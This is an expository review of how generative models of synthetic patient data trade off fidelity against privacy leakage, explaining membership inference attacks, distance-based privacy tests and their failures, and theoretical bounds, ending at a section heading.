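# Fidelity and privacy in generative models of medical data

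## What do fidelity and leakage mean for synthetic patient data?

Synthetic patient data are artificial medical records, signals or scans that stand in for real ones. They come from a generator, a statistical model or neural network fitted to data from real patients. They appeal to researchers because access to original records can take months and an invented patient has no name or address to protect. *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) lists public releases based on US COVID-19 records, English cancer data, French insurance claims and Israeli births.

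A hospital that treats people with HIV and would like outside researchers to study its prescribing can fit a generator to its records and publish the output instead. Kuo, Polizzotto and colleagues did this in *The Health Gym* (2022) with the records of 8,916 people from EuResist, a research database on HIV treatment, and put an artificial cohort of the same size online. Each artificial patient has 60 months of viral loads, immune-cell counts and drugs. Although these patients are artificial, everyone whose record was used to fit the generator has HIV, so anyone who can establish that a neighbour's record was among them learns the neighbour's diagnosis. *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data* (2021) points out that this holds even if the data have no field for HIV status. *On Utility and Privacy in Synthetic Genomic Data* (2021) gives the same example for a cancer cohort.

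Membership in the dataset discloses a person's HIV status only when the candidates come from a wider group, such as all young people in a city. If the person looking already knows that all the candidates have HIV, for example because they come from a clinic's own list, membership adds nothing about the diagnosis. Pilgram and colleagues found that published privacy tests often describe candidates from a wider group but simulate candidates who are already known to share the diagnosis.

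The training set consists of the patients whose records the generator learned from. The holdout set consists of comparable patients whose records were kept out of training, and both groups come from a wider population. Leakage is information in the output about individual training patients beyond what the population alone would reveal. For example, an artificial cohort leaks information if it shows that one particular man was in the database. A finding that a certain HIV drug tends to raise cholesterol is about everyone who takes the drug, including people outside the database, and sharing such findings is the purpose of publishing the cohort.

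### How generators learn and sample

A Bayesian network is a map of which variables depend on which. Fitting one means choosing the links and then estimating, largely by counting, how likely each value is given the values it depends on, such as how often patients of a certain age and sex take a certain drug. To generate a synthetic patient, the program draws age and sex first and then works through the remaining variables in order. *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research* (Baschet, Marque and colleagues, 2026) recommends these networks when people partly know how the variables relate and want to be able to inspect the result.

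A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses each patient into a short list of numbers with some spread around it, and the decoder rebuilds the patient from a random draw within that spread. Training penalises poor rebuilding and lists that stray from a standard bell curve. After training, one can create a synthetic patient by drawing from the bell curve and running only the decoder. Synthetic patients tend towards the average. In *Auditing the Privacy of Synthetic Gene Expression Data*, Tucker, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a VAE fitted to tumour profiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas gave genes less variance than they have in real patients.

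In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network, the generator, turns random numbers into records, and another, the discriminator, scores how real each record looks. Training alternates between improving the discriminator at telling real records from artificial ones and improving the generator at earning high scores. The known failure is mode collapse, in which the generator comes to produce only a few kinds of record that score well. Kuo, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Synthetic Clinical Data that Capture Class Imbalanced Distributions*, warn that a collapsed GAN may omit minority patients and less common treatments altogether.

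Training a diffusion model involves adding random noise to real examples in many small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and teaching a network to reverse those steps. The trained network generates new examples by starting from pure noise and removing it gradually. An autoregressive model generates a patient record one item at a time, as a language model generates a sentence, drawing each item from probabilities that depend on the items before it. *CEHR-GPT* (2024) generates whole patient timelines this way.

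In *A review on generative AI models for synthetic medical text, time series*, Loni, Poursalim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 studies. They found that GANs were dominant for signals such as heart traces, GPT-style autoregressive models were most common for clinical text, and Bayesian networks and related models were used mostly for records of repeated visits. In their basic form, all these methods are trained to produce data that resembles the training set, and that objective does not distinguish patterns in the population from details peculiar to one patient.

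### Several ways to resemble real data

Distributional fidelity is how closely the synthetic data as a whole match the statistics of real data. These statistics include the average of each variable and the relations between variables, and a generator can get the averages right but the relations wrong. Suppose a real dataset has 50 women and 50 men, and 10 of the men have prostate cancer. A program that draws sex and diagnosis separately, each at its correct rate, will produce about 50 women and about 10 cases of prostate cancer per 100 patients, but about five of those cases will be in women.

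Yan, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *A Multifaceted Benchmarking of Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Models*, compared such a program, as a baseline, with five GANs, using records from two US medical centres. It reproduced the frequency of individual diagnoses and drugs better than any of the GANs, but on the Vanderbilt University records it came last on all six other quality measures, including correlations. The GANs also made errors, and more than half of the artificial prostate-cancer patients from one of them were female. Such records fail on clinical plausibility, the requirement that each record could belong to a real patient. *Improving Clinical Validity in Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Using Best-of-N Sampling* measures this as the share of records that break at least one clinical rule, and reports it separately from fidelity.

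Utility is how well the data serve a task, usually training a model that then has to work on real patients. The HIV cohort shows that utility can be much lower than fidelity suggests. Of its 13 variables, 12 passed a statistical test for matching the real distribution, and the correlations looked right too. Kuo and colleagues then trained one treatment-recommending program on the real records and another on the artificial ones. The program trained on artificial records chose one drug combination 23.73% of the time, though the other program never chose it. A likely reason is that the dataset splits each regimen into five variables, which allow 1,152 combinations, while the real patients used only 50. Artificial records can therefore match each variable well and still contain many regimens that no doctor had prescribed.

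Some papers, such as *Synthetic data generation methods for longitudinal and time series health data*, classify fidelity under utility. Given results like these, it seems better to treat the two separately.

Pointwise fidelity is how closely one synthetic or reconstructed signal matches one real signal, sample by sample. It makes sense when there is a right answer, as when an algorithm fills in a missing stretch of a patient's heart trace. A generator of new patients has no right answer to match, and if its output matches a training patient point by point, it has copied that patient's data.

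### From overfitting to reconstruction

Overfitting means fitting features of the training set that do not hold in the population. If the four oldest patients in the training set all took the same rare drug, an overfitted generator will produce records in which ninety-year-olds generally take it. Memorisation goes further, because the generator stores training examples closely enough to reproduce them exactly or almost exactly. Neither harms anyone until someone exploits it. Privacy researchers call that person the adversary and classify attacks roughly by how much they reveal.

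Membership inference reveals the least information, only whether a person's data were used in training. Overfitting makes it possible because the synthetic records are then closer to training patients than to comparable patients in the holdout set.

In attribute inference, an adversary who already knows a few facts about a person, such as age and sex, uses the synthetic data to predict another, such as a diagnosis. A correct prediction does not by itself show leakage, because medical data are meant to help predict diagnoses. Pilgram and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the results with those for people who were not in the training set. If an adversary using the synthetic data can guess smoking status correctly for 80% of training patients and 80% of outsiders, the adversary has learned a general pattern about smoking. If the 80% accuracy for training patients falls to 60% for outsiders,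 the 20-point difference is leakage about the training patients.

Reconstruction, the recovery of all or most of a training patient's record or scan, is the most severe disclosure. It generally brings the lesser disclosures with it, because anyone who can extract a recognisable record from a generator also learns that the record was in the training data. This ranking is based on the amount of information disclosed, which may not match the harm done. Revealing whether someone was in an HIV cohort could harm them more than reconstructing their blood-pressure chart.

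Most of the evidence on leakage concerns membership, partly because membership is easier to measure. *Should we synthesize more than we need* left out attribute inference because no existing tool could properly separate it from ordinary knowledge of the population. *Methods for Generating and Evaluating Synthetic Longitudinal Patient Data*, a systematic review, found that only 53% of the studies it covered examined privacy risks, and most of those looked at membership.

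A leakage figure is close to uninterpretable without a fidelity figure, because a generator that does not work can easily have low leakage. Random noise, for example, reveals nothing about any patient. In the benchmark by Yan and colleagues, the program that sampled each feature separately posed the lowest membership risk, while the GAN with the best utility on most measures posed the highest risk on all three privacy measures. In *Generation and evaluation of synthetic patient data*, a comparison on cancer-registry records, a GAN called MC-MedGAN resisted membership attacks best, but Kuo and colleagues cite the same comparison as evidence that this family of GANs produced data with too little variety.

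### What the adversary holds

In every membership attack, the adversary already has all or part of a person's record and wants to know whether that record was in the training set. In simulations by Pilgram and colleagues, the average vulnerability measured fell as the attack used more attributes, so more knowledge of the target does not always make for a stronger test.

The weakest adversary has only the published synthetic data and can check whether an artificial patient is unusually close to the target. But a typical patient is close to many artificial patients, whether or not the generator was trained on that patient's record. An adversary who also has reference data, meaning records of comparable real patients, can correct for this. Tucker and colleagues measure the target's distance from the nearest synthetic profile and from the nearest reference profile. If the target is much closer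 to the synthetic data than the reference data would suggest, it was probably in the training set. Ghasemian, Gerido and Ayday (2026), in *Quantifying Membership Inference Risks in Genomic Data Sharing*, base a pre-publication check for genomic data on this auxiliary information.

The strongest adversary has the generator itself and can query it at will or inspect its parameters. A hospital prevents this access if it publishes only a file of artificial patient records instead of the model.

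Papers use different names for these positions. Tucker and colleagues call an attack "no-box" if it uses only published data, "black-box" if it queries the model and "white-box" if it looks inside the model. In *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026), "black-box" means that the attacker has only the synthetic data. A claim that a dataset withstood black-box attacks therefore needs to be checked against the paper's own definition.

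### How to read an attack's score

A membership attack scores each candidate patient on how likely they are to be in the training data. The usual summary of its performance is the attack AUC, the probability that a random training patient scores higher than a random patient outside the training data. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

In an example with ten candidates, five training patients and five outsiders, there are 25 ways to pair a training patient with an outsider. Attack A ranks three training patients first, then all five outsiders, then the other two training patients. The first three each outrank five outsiders and the last two outrank none, so the attack gets 15 pairs right and has an AUC of 0.6. Attack B ranks two outsiders first, then all five training patients, then the other three outsiders. Each training patient outranks three outsiders, so this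 attack also gets 15 pairs right and has an AUC of 0.6.

These attacks are very different for the patients. An adversary using A can name three of the five training patients without a mistake, but one using B wrongly accuses two people before naming anyone correctly. The true positive rate at a low false positive rate captures this difference. It is the share of training patients identified when few outsiders are wrongly accused. With no false accusations allowed, it is 60% for A and zero for B.

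The same thing happens with real data. Tucker and colleagues report two variants of their attack on breast-cancer profiles with nearly equal AUCs, 0.717 and 0.709. When 1% of patients outside the training set were wrongly flagged as members, the first variant identified 15% of training patients and the second 35%. Both figures come from a single simulated split, so they are only indicative. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argues more generally for reporting attack success at false positive rates of 0.1% or lower, and gives the example of a standard attack that identified no members of the training set at that level.

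A true positive rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate. In the cancer-registry comparison, the attack found about 90% of training patients for most generators, but it did so by flagging nearly every candidate. Only half of the people it flagged had been in the training set, the same proportion as among all candidates.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) stresses that even a low false positive rate can mislead when members are rare. Suppose the hospital's HIV cohort has 1,000 patients, and an adversary tests all 100,000 adults in the city with an attack that correctly flags 20% of members and wrongly flags 1% of outsiders. The attack flags 200 members and 990 outsiders, so a flagged person has about a 17% chance of having been in the cohort. That is far from proof, but it is 17 times the chance for a random resident,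 and an insurer or employer might act on it anyway.

### One question in two forms

Synthetic data that more closely resembles real data is usually expected to be less private. One way to test this is to compare different generators on the same patients. Yan and colleagues did so and found that every pairing of a quality measure with a privacy measure correlated negatively. Öztürk, Afonja and colleagues (2026), in *Community benchmarking of generative models for privacy-preserving synthetic bulk RNA-seq data generation*, organised a comparison across generators of gene-expression data. However, weak generators may account for much of such a pattern. A generator that draws every feature separately produces poor data and leaks little, both because it ignores how features combine in real patients. We learn little from this about how improving a decent generator affects privacy.

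Other studies compare versions or settings of a single generator. *Benchmarking Recent Single-Cell Synthetic Data Generation Methods on the OneK1K Dataset* (2026) compares two versions of a generator for single-cell gene data that differ only in how they fill in the less variable genes. Copying those genes from training cells let membership inference attacks succeed, and replacing them with random draws cut the leakage substantially. *Privacy-by-Design Approach to Generate Two Virtual Clinical Trials for Multiple Sclerosis* describes 2,160 synthetic datasets made with one method under different settings. Protection against membership inference was the hardest privacy measure to optimise.

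The HIV cohort is another such case. In their follow-up, Kuo and colleagues added a VAE to the GAN, along with a memory that stores encoded features of real patients and feeds them, with some noise, to the generator. The synthetic data regained its variety of drug combinations, and a program trained on it recommended treatments much like those learned from real records. Their privacy checks looked for exact copies and for matches on sex and ethnicity, but did not include a membership attack. These checks cannot show whether the generator improved by capturing how doctors combine HIV drugs or by staying closer to the particular patients in its memory.

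## Must a closer match to patient data reveal who was in it?

Two imaginary generators mark the extremes. One only copies its training patients, and the other knows the whole population.

The resampling generator stores every training record and produces each synthetic patient by copying one at random. A large enough file of its output has the same averages, correlations and rare combinations as the training set, because it contains only copies of training records. It also exposes everyone in the training set, since an adversary who has a neighbour's record can search the file for it to learn whether the neighbour was included. Even a file the same size as the training set would contain about 63% of the training patients, and one ten times larger would contain practically all of them.

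The population generator draws each synthetic patient from the true distribution of patients. Its output is perfectly faithful and reveals nothing about membership, because it doesn't depend on who took part in the study. It may produce a record that closely resembles a training patient's, but it is just as likely to produce one that resembles an outsider's. Dwork, Smith and colleagues make the same point about published averages in a footnote to *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts*: anyone who already knew the population's true averages could publish them and ignore the data.

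So matching the patient population does not in itself require revealing who was in the training data. But nobody has a generator that matches the population exactly. Researchers have only a sample of patients, and they often use it both to train their generator and to judge how faithful it is.

### Why fidelity scores can favour copying

Suppose the training set has n patients, each record has d independent numerical features with a variance of one, and both generators produce a very large file. A simple fidelity score is the squared difference between the synthetic and real averages, summed over the features, so lower is better.

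If the real averages come from the training set, the resampling generator scores 0. The population generator scores about d/n, because the averages of n patients differ slightly from the true averages. With 1,000 patients and 978 features (the number of genes in the L1000 panel often used in gene-expression research), that is 0.98, so the perfect generator scores worse than the one that copies patients.

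Comparing with a holdout set of another 1,000 patients reverses the order. The population generator still scores 0.98, but the resampling generator scores 1.96, because the sampling error of the training set adds to that of the holdout set. This is a good reason to measure fidelity on holdout patients, but it doesn't make the score a test of privacy. With a million patients in each set, the scores would be about 0.001 and 0.002, a difference few people would notice, and the resampling generator would still output real records.

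Scores that compare records one by one favour copying even more strongly. Suppose, for simplicity, that the 978 features are independent successive readings of a heart trace. A copy of a training trace has a squared distance of zero from the original. A generator that produces the population's average trace for every patient has an average squared distance of 978 from a given training trace. One that draws new patients from the true distribution has an average squared distance of 1,956, because its traces vary around the average as much as the real ones do. Pointwise fidelity to the training traces therefore ranks the copier first, the generator that gives everyone the same trace second, and the one that draws from the true distribution last.

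For the same reason, a test of how well an algorithm fills gaps in a trace should use patients held out of training, because a low error measured only on training patients can result from memorization.

### The most that any attacker can gain

Real generators lie between the two imaginary ones, so we need a measure of how much they leak. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines one using a game. A referee draws a training set from the population, trains a model on it and tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, the referee picks a random patient from the training set, and if it lands tails, a fresh patient from the population. An adversary sees the patient's record and the model, and guesses how the coin landed. *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (2025) uses the same game but gives the adversary a published synthetic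 dataset instead of the model.

Membership advantage is an attack's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. An attack that flags 30% of training patients and 10% of outsiders has an advantage of 0.2, as does one that flags 20% of training patients and no outsiders. Like the AUC, the advantage can therefore be the same for attacks that wrongly flag different numbers of outsiders.

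This advantage cannot exceed the total variation distance between two probability distributions over possible files. One comes from running the whole process, from recruiting patients to publishing a file, many times with a particular man in the training set, and the other from running it many times without him. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of files.

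Any attack amounts to a set of files for which the adversary would answer "he was in". The true positive rate is the probability that the published file is in this set when the man took part, and the false positive rate is the same probability when he did not. The attack's advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so it cannot exceed the largest such difference for any set of files, which is the total variation distance. Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, show that an attack reaches this maximum if it answers "in" whenever the published file is more probable with the man than without him.

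The ceiling applies even to attackers with unlimited computing power and to attacks not yet invented. Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida (2023), in *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, derive a similar limit for a randomly chosen patient, and point out that other attacks may succeed even if some fail. Further processing cannot increase their measure unless it uses the training data again. A hospital therefore leaks no more by publishing a file drawn from its generator than by publishing the generator itself.

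This bound depends only on how much the output changes when one patient replaces another, not on fidelity. Differential privacy limits that change in advance. The distance is zero for the population generator and close to one for the resampling generator with a large file, although both have high fidelity, the first to the population and the second to the patient data.

### Leakage with and without overfitting

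The total variation distance is usually impractical to calculate for a real generator, but Yeom and colleagues found a lower limit that is much easier to measure. It uses the model's loss, which measures how badly the model does on a given record. The generalisation gap is the average loss on new patients minus the average loss on training patients. A large gap is the usual sign of overfitting.

Suppose the loss never exceeds some value B. The adversary looks up the loss on the target's record and answers "outsider" with probability equal to that loss divided by B. For both outsiders and members, the rate of "outsider" answers is then the group's average loss divided by B. The advantage is the difference between the two rates, which equals the generalisation gap divided by B. If a program diagnoses 95% of training patients correctly but only 80% of new ones, this crude attack has an advantage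 of 0.15.

The algebra works for any score with an upper limit, so it also applies to synthetic data. For example, the score could be the distance from a real record to the nearest synthetic record, capped at 10. If that distance averages 3 for training patients and 4 for holdout patients, some attack has an advantage of at least 0.1. *Synth-MIA* (2025) uses the term "distributional overfitting" for synthetic data that resemble the training set too closely compared with the wider population.

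In extreme cases the attack becomes almost perfect. Aubinais and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated data for 2,500 steps, after which its loss was below one millionth on every training example but on almost no new ones. An adversary can then identify the training examples by checking whether the loss is that small.

A small gap is weaker evidence, because it gives only a lower limit on what the best attack can do. Yeom and colleagues prove this with a rigged training program. The program uses secret keys to derive strange inputs from the training records, then trains the model to give coded answers to them. The model behaves almost as before on ordinary inputs, but anyone with the keys can tell nearly perfectly whether a record was in the training data. When they built this into deep image-recognition networks, the networks lost very little accuracy.

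Something similar can happen without rigging. Suppose a generator trained on 10,000 patients copies a training record once in every 1,000 draws and otherwise samples from the true distribution. A file of 10,000 synthetic patients would contain about ten real ones. The averages and correlations would hardly change, the generalisation gap would be tiny, and the attack AUC would stay near 0.5. However, an adversary who held those ten patients' records could be almost certain that they were in the training data. The model and the data determine which patients a generator copies and how late in training the copying starts.

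### Traces in accurate averages

A generator that copies no patient's record can still reveal who was in its training data, because it learns about the population from a limited number of patients. Each patient pulls the sample's averages slightly towards their own values. The pull on any one average is negligible, but an adversary can add up the pulls across many averages to infer whether a particular patient was included.

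Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, tested whether a particular person's DNA was present in a mixture of many people's DNA. They used SNPs, positions in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter. At each SNP, they checked whether the person's DNA was closer to the letter frequencies in the mixture or to those in a reference population, then added up the results over some 500,000 SNPs. In laboratory mixtures from more than 40 people, they identified every contributor without a false positive, including people who had supplied only around 0.2% of the DNA. Using 50,000 SNPs worked just as well.

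Researchers studying the genetics of disease had been publishing such frequencies freely, assuming that they did not reveal who took part. *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies* (Visscher and Hill, 2009) reports that the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust restricted access to the frequencies as a result.

In *Needles in the Haystack*, Braun, Rowe and colleagues (2009) found that the original test's results were sensitive to its assumptions, which made it hard to set a threshold for calling someone a member. One reason, as Bruce Weir notes in *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data*, is that SNPs are correlated. When Visscher and Hill simulated a study of 1,000 people with a reference sample of only 100, Homer's statistic flagged 99.4% of outsiders as members. Their own test flagged 6.5% of outsiders, close to the intended 5%, and still found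 69% of members. Membership therefore did leave a detectable trace, and the errors came from how Homer and colleagues had tested for it.

### How strong the trace is

A sample contains n patients, each with d independent features of variance one. The target's record is x, the population's true averages are μ, and the sample averages, which the adversary reads off the synthetic data, are x̄. The adversary multiplies x − μ by x̄ − μ, feature by feature, and adds up the products. The sum is large if the sample averages deviate from the population averages in the same direction as the target's record.

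For an outsider, x − μ and x̄ − μ are unrelated, so the sum averages 0. A member's record makes up 1/n of x̄, so x̄ − μ contains (x − μ)/n and the sum averages d/n. The standard deviation of the sum is about √(d/n) in both cases.

The difference between a member's sum and an outsider's therefore averages d/n, with a standard deviation of √(2d/n). The attack AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is about Φ(√(d/2n)). Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The table gives the results for 978 features. Its last column uses a formula from Azize and Basu, and random guessing would score 1% in that column.

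| Patients in training set | Typical error of each average | Attack AUC | Members found when 1% of outsiders are wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.99 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.59 | 2.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.53 | 1.3% |

These figures assume that the adversary can read the sample averages exactly. If the generator is centred on those averages but the hospital publishes only 1,000 synthetic patients, sampling noise in the file lowers the AUC for 1,000 training patients from 0.76 to about 0.69. On the other hand, a generator that also reproduces the correlations reveals up to 477,753 more statistics, one for each pair of features, and a better attack could use those too.

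Correlation between features reduces the effective d. Ten genes that always rise and fall together give the adversary only as much information as one. The correction that Visscher and Hill derive for genetic markers amounts to dividing d by 1 + (d − 1)r², where r² is the average squared correlation between pairs of features. With an r² of only 0.01, 978 features are equivalent to about 91, and the AUC for 1,000 patients falls from 0.76 to 0.58.

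Genomes remain exposed even after this correction. Visscher and Hill estimate that human SNPs carry about as much information as 50,000 independent ones. Identifying 80% of a study's members while wrongly flagging 5% of outsiders takes about six independent SNPs per participant, so someone with a very large reference sample could do it using the SNP frequencies from a study of about 8,000 people. Because of this ratio, *A Prospective Analysis of Genetic Variants Associated with Human Lifespan*, which used data from AncestryDNA customers, released statistics for only a subset of SNPs.

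An adversary who knows the correlations can rescale the features to correct for them and regain the lost power. Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, studied how many reference patients an adversary needs to do this without knowing the correlations in advance. When the published averages contain added noise, that number can be many times the size of the training set. Current attacks need only about as many reference patients as training patients and cannot benefit from more. Haghifam and colleagues conclude that privacy tests based on these attacks may underestimate the risk where information about the population is easy to get.

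### When theory predicts a trade-off

A hospital with 1,000 patients and 978 independent features per patient could lower the AUC from 0.76 by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each average. In the analysis by Haghifam and colleagues, noise with standard deviation ρ has the same effect on leakage as increasing the number of patients from n to n + n²ρ², which is 11,000 here. The AUC would fall to about 0.58, but the typical error of each average would rise from 0.032 to 0.105.

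The hospital could instead recruit until it has 11,000 patients. The AUC is again about 0.58, and the typical error falls to just under 0.01. Adding noise and adding patients give the same protection, but the typical error is eleven times as large with noise.

Theory therefore predicts a trade-off when the training set is fixed, the generator already captures everything that can be learned about the population from the sample, and no other information is available. The trade-off gets sharper as the number of features per patient grows. Dwork and colleagues proved that with enough features, no choice of noise avoids it. Their attack uses the target's record, the published averages and the record of one other person from the population. It works against any method whose averages are reasonably close to the true ones, once the number of features is around the square of the number of patients,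 or about a million for a cohort of 1,000.

The more accurate the published averages are, the fewer features an adversary needs to trace a patient. For 1,000 patients and averages accurate to within 0.1, a version of the attack with a larger reference group needs on the order of 10,000 features. These theorems also cover synthetic data, because anyone can compute averages from a synthetic file, and they apply to accuracy about the population, not just the sample. When features far outnumber patients and nobody knows the population in advance, even accuracy about the population lets an adversary trace some of the patients, though not necessarily all. A method could compute its averages from only 100 of the 1,000 patients and still be accurate to about 0.1, and the attack could not trace the 900 whose data it didn't use.

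Bigger models may also bring fidelity and privacy into conflict. Linear regression models with more parameters than training examples can predict well on new data even though they fit the training data perfectly. *Parameters or Privacy* (Tan, Mason and colleagues, 2022) proves that membership leakage from such models rises with the number of parameters. It also rises with ridge regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients commonly used against overfitting. These models make predictions rather than generate patient data, so the results may not carry over to generative models, but they are a reason to doubt that every remedy for overfitting also protects privacy.

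### When both can improve

More patients improve both fidelity and privacy, as the table shows. Aubinais and colleagues prove a general version of the privacy result for models computed from sample averages. With the number of features fixed, an attacker's best possible advantage has an upper limit proportional to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of patients halves that limit.

Reducing overfitting can also improve both fidelity and privacy without changing which patients are in the training set. Details that hold only in that set make the synthetic data less like the population and help an adversary detect who was in it. I expect removing these details to help only up to a point.

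 Once the overfitting is gone, what remains is the trace in accurate statistics, and reducing that costs accuracy.

Outside knowledge can also improve both fidelity and privacy. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a frequency that can take only two well-separated values. If earlier research has shown that the share of patients with some mutation is either 20% or 60%, depending on the region, the generator needs its own patients' data only to choose between the two. Replacing one patient almost never changes that choice, so the published figure is accurate and an adversary cannot use it to work out who was in the data.

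Coarse records have a similar effect. Aubinais and colleagues show that if each record can take only K different forms, no training method can give an adversary an average advantage above √(K − 1)/(2√n). This limit applies even to the resampling generator, which exposes people only because their records are distinctive. The 8,916 people in the HIV cohort used 50 different drug combinations. If the researchers had published only one combination per patient, the average advantage could not have exceeded about 0.04, even if the list were copied exactly. A full 60-month history of viral loads, cell counts and drugs is probably unique to each patient, so the limit would offer no protection.

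## How is leakage measured, and which measures miss it?

Nobody can calculate the most that an adversary could learn from a real generator, so hospitals and researchers use indirect measures. The ones that need the least computation measure how close the synthetic records are to the training records. Others need more computation because they simulate a membership attack and count how often it succeeds. The two kinds often disagree, usually because the attack succeeds even though the distances appear safe.

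### Distances to real records

The distance to closest record (DCR) is the distance from a synthetic record to the nearest real one. It is usually the sum of the differences in numerical features, such as blood pressure, and the mismatches in categories, such as diagnosis. A DCR of zero means the synthetic record is identical to a real one.

*The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) describes the pass-fail test that companies and researchers commonly build on this distance. The data holder calculates the DCR of every synthetic record and finds the 5th percentile, the value that only 5% of the records fall below. The synthetic data pass if this value is at least as large as the 5th percentile for holdout patients. Some papers leave out the holdout set and report the average DCR as a privacy score, treating higher values as safer.

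The nearest-neighbour distance ratio divides a synthetic record's distance to its nearest real record by its distance to the second nearest. A ratio near 0 means the record resembles one real patient far more than any other, while a ratio near 1 means at least two real patients are at a similar distance from it.

The identical-match test counts the synthetic records that exactly match a training record and compares that count with the number that match a holdout record. Some matches occur by chance in any representative dataset, and deleting them before publication weakens privacy. Platzer and Reutterer (2021) point out in *Holdout-Based Empirical Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* that if a record that should appear in a very large synthetic file is missing, an adversary can conclude that it was in the training set.

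Platzer and Reutterer's measure is the share of synthetic records that lie closer to a training record than to any holdout record, with ties split evenly. It requires a holdout set of the same size as the training set. A generator that learned only population-level patterns should score about 50%, and one that copies its training patients should score close to 100%.

Nearest-neighbour adversarial accuracy tests whether each record, real or synthetic, is closer to its nearest neighbour in its own set than to its nearest neighbour in the other set. The score is the share of records for which this is true, averaged over the two sets. It is about 0.5 if the sets look alike, near 1 if they are easy to tell apart and near 0 if the synthetic records lie very close to the real ones. Copying lowers the score against the training set but not against the holdout set, so the gap between the two scores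 measures leakage.

All these measures summarise a whole file, so unrealistic records can hide copied ones. Suppose a file of 10,000 synthetic patients contains 400 near copies of training patients, and the other 9,600 are so unrealistic that they lie further from the training set than real patients do. The 5th percentile is the 500th smallest distance, which belongs to one of the unrealistic records, so the file passes the DCR test. It also passes the identical-match test, because none of the copies is exact. The share of records closer to the training set than to the holdout set would be about 52%, close to the ideal of 50%.

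### Simulated attacks

The simplest membership attack measures the distance from the target's record to the nearest synthetic record, and a small distance counts as evidence of membership. This resembles DCR measured in the opposite direction, but the tester also runs the attack on holdout patients and reports how well the distances separate training patients from holdout patients.

The calibrated version subtracts this distance from the distance to the nearest reference record, to allow for the close neighbours that typical patients have anyway.

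An attack called DOMIAS compares densities instead of single neighbours. It estimates how densely synthetic records and reference records cluster around the target, then divides the synthetic density by the reference density. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 records in each set resemble a man with ordinary blood pressure. The ratio is 1, so his many synthetic look-alikes are not evidence that his record was in the training data. If 6 in every 1,000 synthetic records resemble a woman with a rare combination of diagnoses, but only 2 in every 1,000 reference records do, the ratio is 3, and the generator has probably overfitted to someone like her.

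An adversary can also train a classifier to distinguish synthetic records from reference records. If it classifies the target record as synthetic, that is evidence of membership. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) combines several attacks by feeding their scores and the patient's features into another model. It includes the features because a close neighbour is weaker evidence in a crowded region than at the edge of the data.

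Shadow-model attacks demand much more of the adversary, who must know what kind of generator the hospital used and have many similar records. The adversary trains hundreds of such generators, half of them with the target's record in the training data, and produces a synthetic dataset from each. In the version that Yao and colleagues used, the adversary then chooses random subsets of the target's attributes, such as age and occupation, and counts how many synthetic records match the target on each subset. From these counts, a classifier learns to recognise datasets from generators trained on the target's record, so the adversary does not have to guess in advance what form the leakage takes.

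*Synth-MIA* argues that shadow-model attacks are unrealistic because a hospital can defeat them by keeping its choice of generator secret. This is a fair point about the typical adversary, but the choice may become known, and a hospital that wants to know its worst-case risk has good reason to attack its own data using everything it knows.

### Datasets that passed and still leaked

Yao and colleagues compared the distance tests with shadow-model attacks, using only census and bank data, none of it medical. In the main experiment, they paired records from a US census, a UK census and a Portuguese bank with three older kinds of generator: one that draws each feature separately, a Bayesian network called BayNet and a GAN called CTGAN. They produced more than 10,000 synthetic datasets across the nine setups.

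In each setup they attacked 100 unusual records, because attacks tend to work best on these. For each record they trained 1,000 shadow models to build the attack and another 1,000 generators to test it. Half of the test generators had the target record in their training set, and half had another person's record in its place. The AUC here is the chance that a dataset from a generator trained on the target scores higher than one from a generator that was not, so it measures one person's exposure rather than an average over many people.

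In seven of the nine setups, every dataset passed both the DCR test and a stricter test that also checked the nearest-neighbour distance ratio and identical matches. Yet in most setups the attack had an AUC of at least 0.6 for a substantial share of the targets, and above 0.8 for some.

Both exceptions came from BayNet, where 12% of the datasets failed the stricter test on the UK census and 0.4% failed on the bank data. Yao and colleagues report that the attack worked equally well on the UK census when they excluded the failed datasets. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the 88% that passed would dominate the result either way.

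The average DCR was no more informative. For BayNet on the US census, the AUCs ranged from about 0.5 to 1.0 with no visible relation to the average DCR. Moving the DCR test from the 5th percentile to any other percentile from 0 to 10 did not help either, as every dataset in that setup still passed.

Unusual records might exaggerate the problem, so Yao and colleagues repeated the attack for all 1,000 training records in the same setup. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 records and at least 0.8 for 54. A large hospital database might leak less than this training set of only 1,000 people.

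Distance measures can miss a leak through a single revealing value, because one value barely affects a distance that gives every feature equal weight. The most exposed person in the study had the only record in the US census data with "Holland-Netherlands" as the country of birth. CTGAN models trained with that record produced the value in 92% of cases, and models trained without it never did. The attack on this record had an AUC of 0.94. Checking only whether the value appears would have had an AUC of 0.96, without any shadow models. But the synthetic records with this value differed from the real one in many other ways, and other synthetic records were closer to it. In a hospital's data, the revealing value could be a rare diagnosis.

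### Diffusion models and DCR

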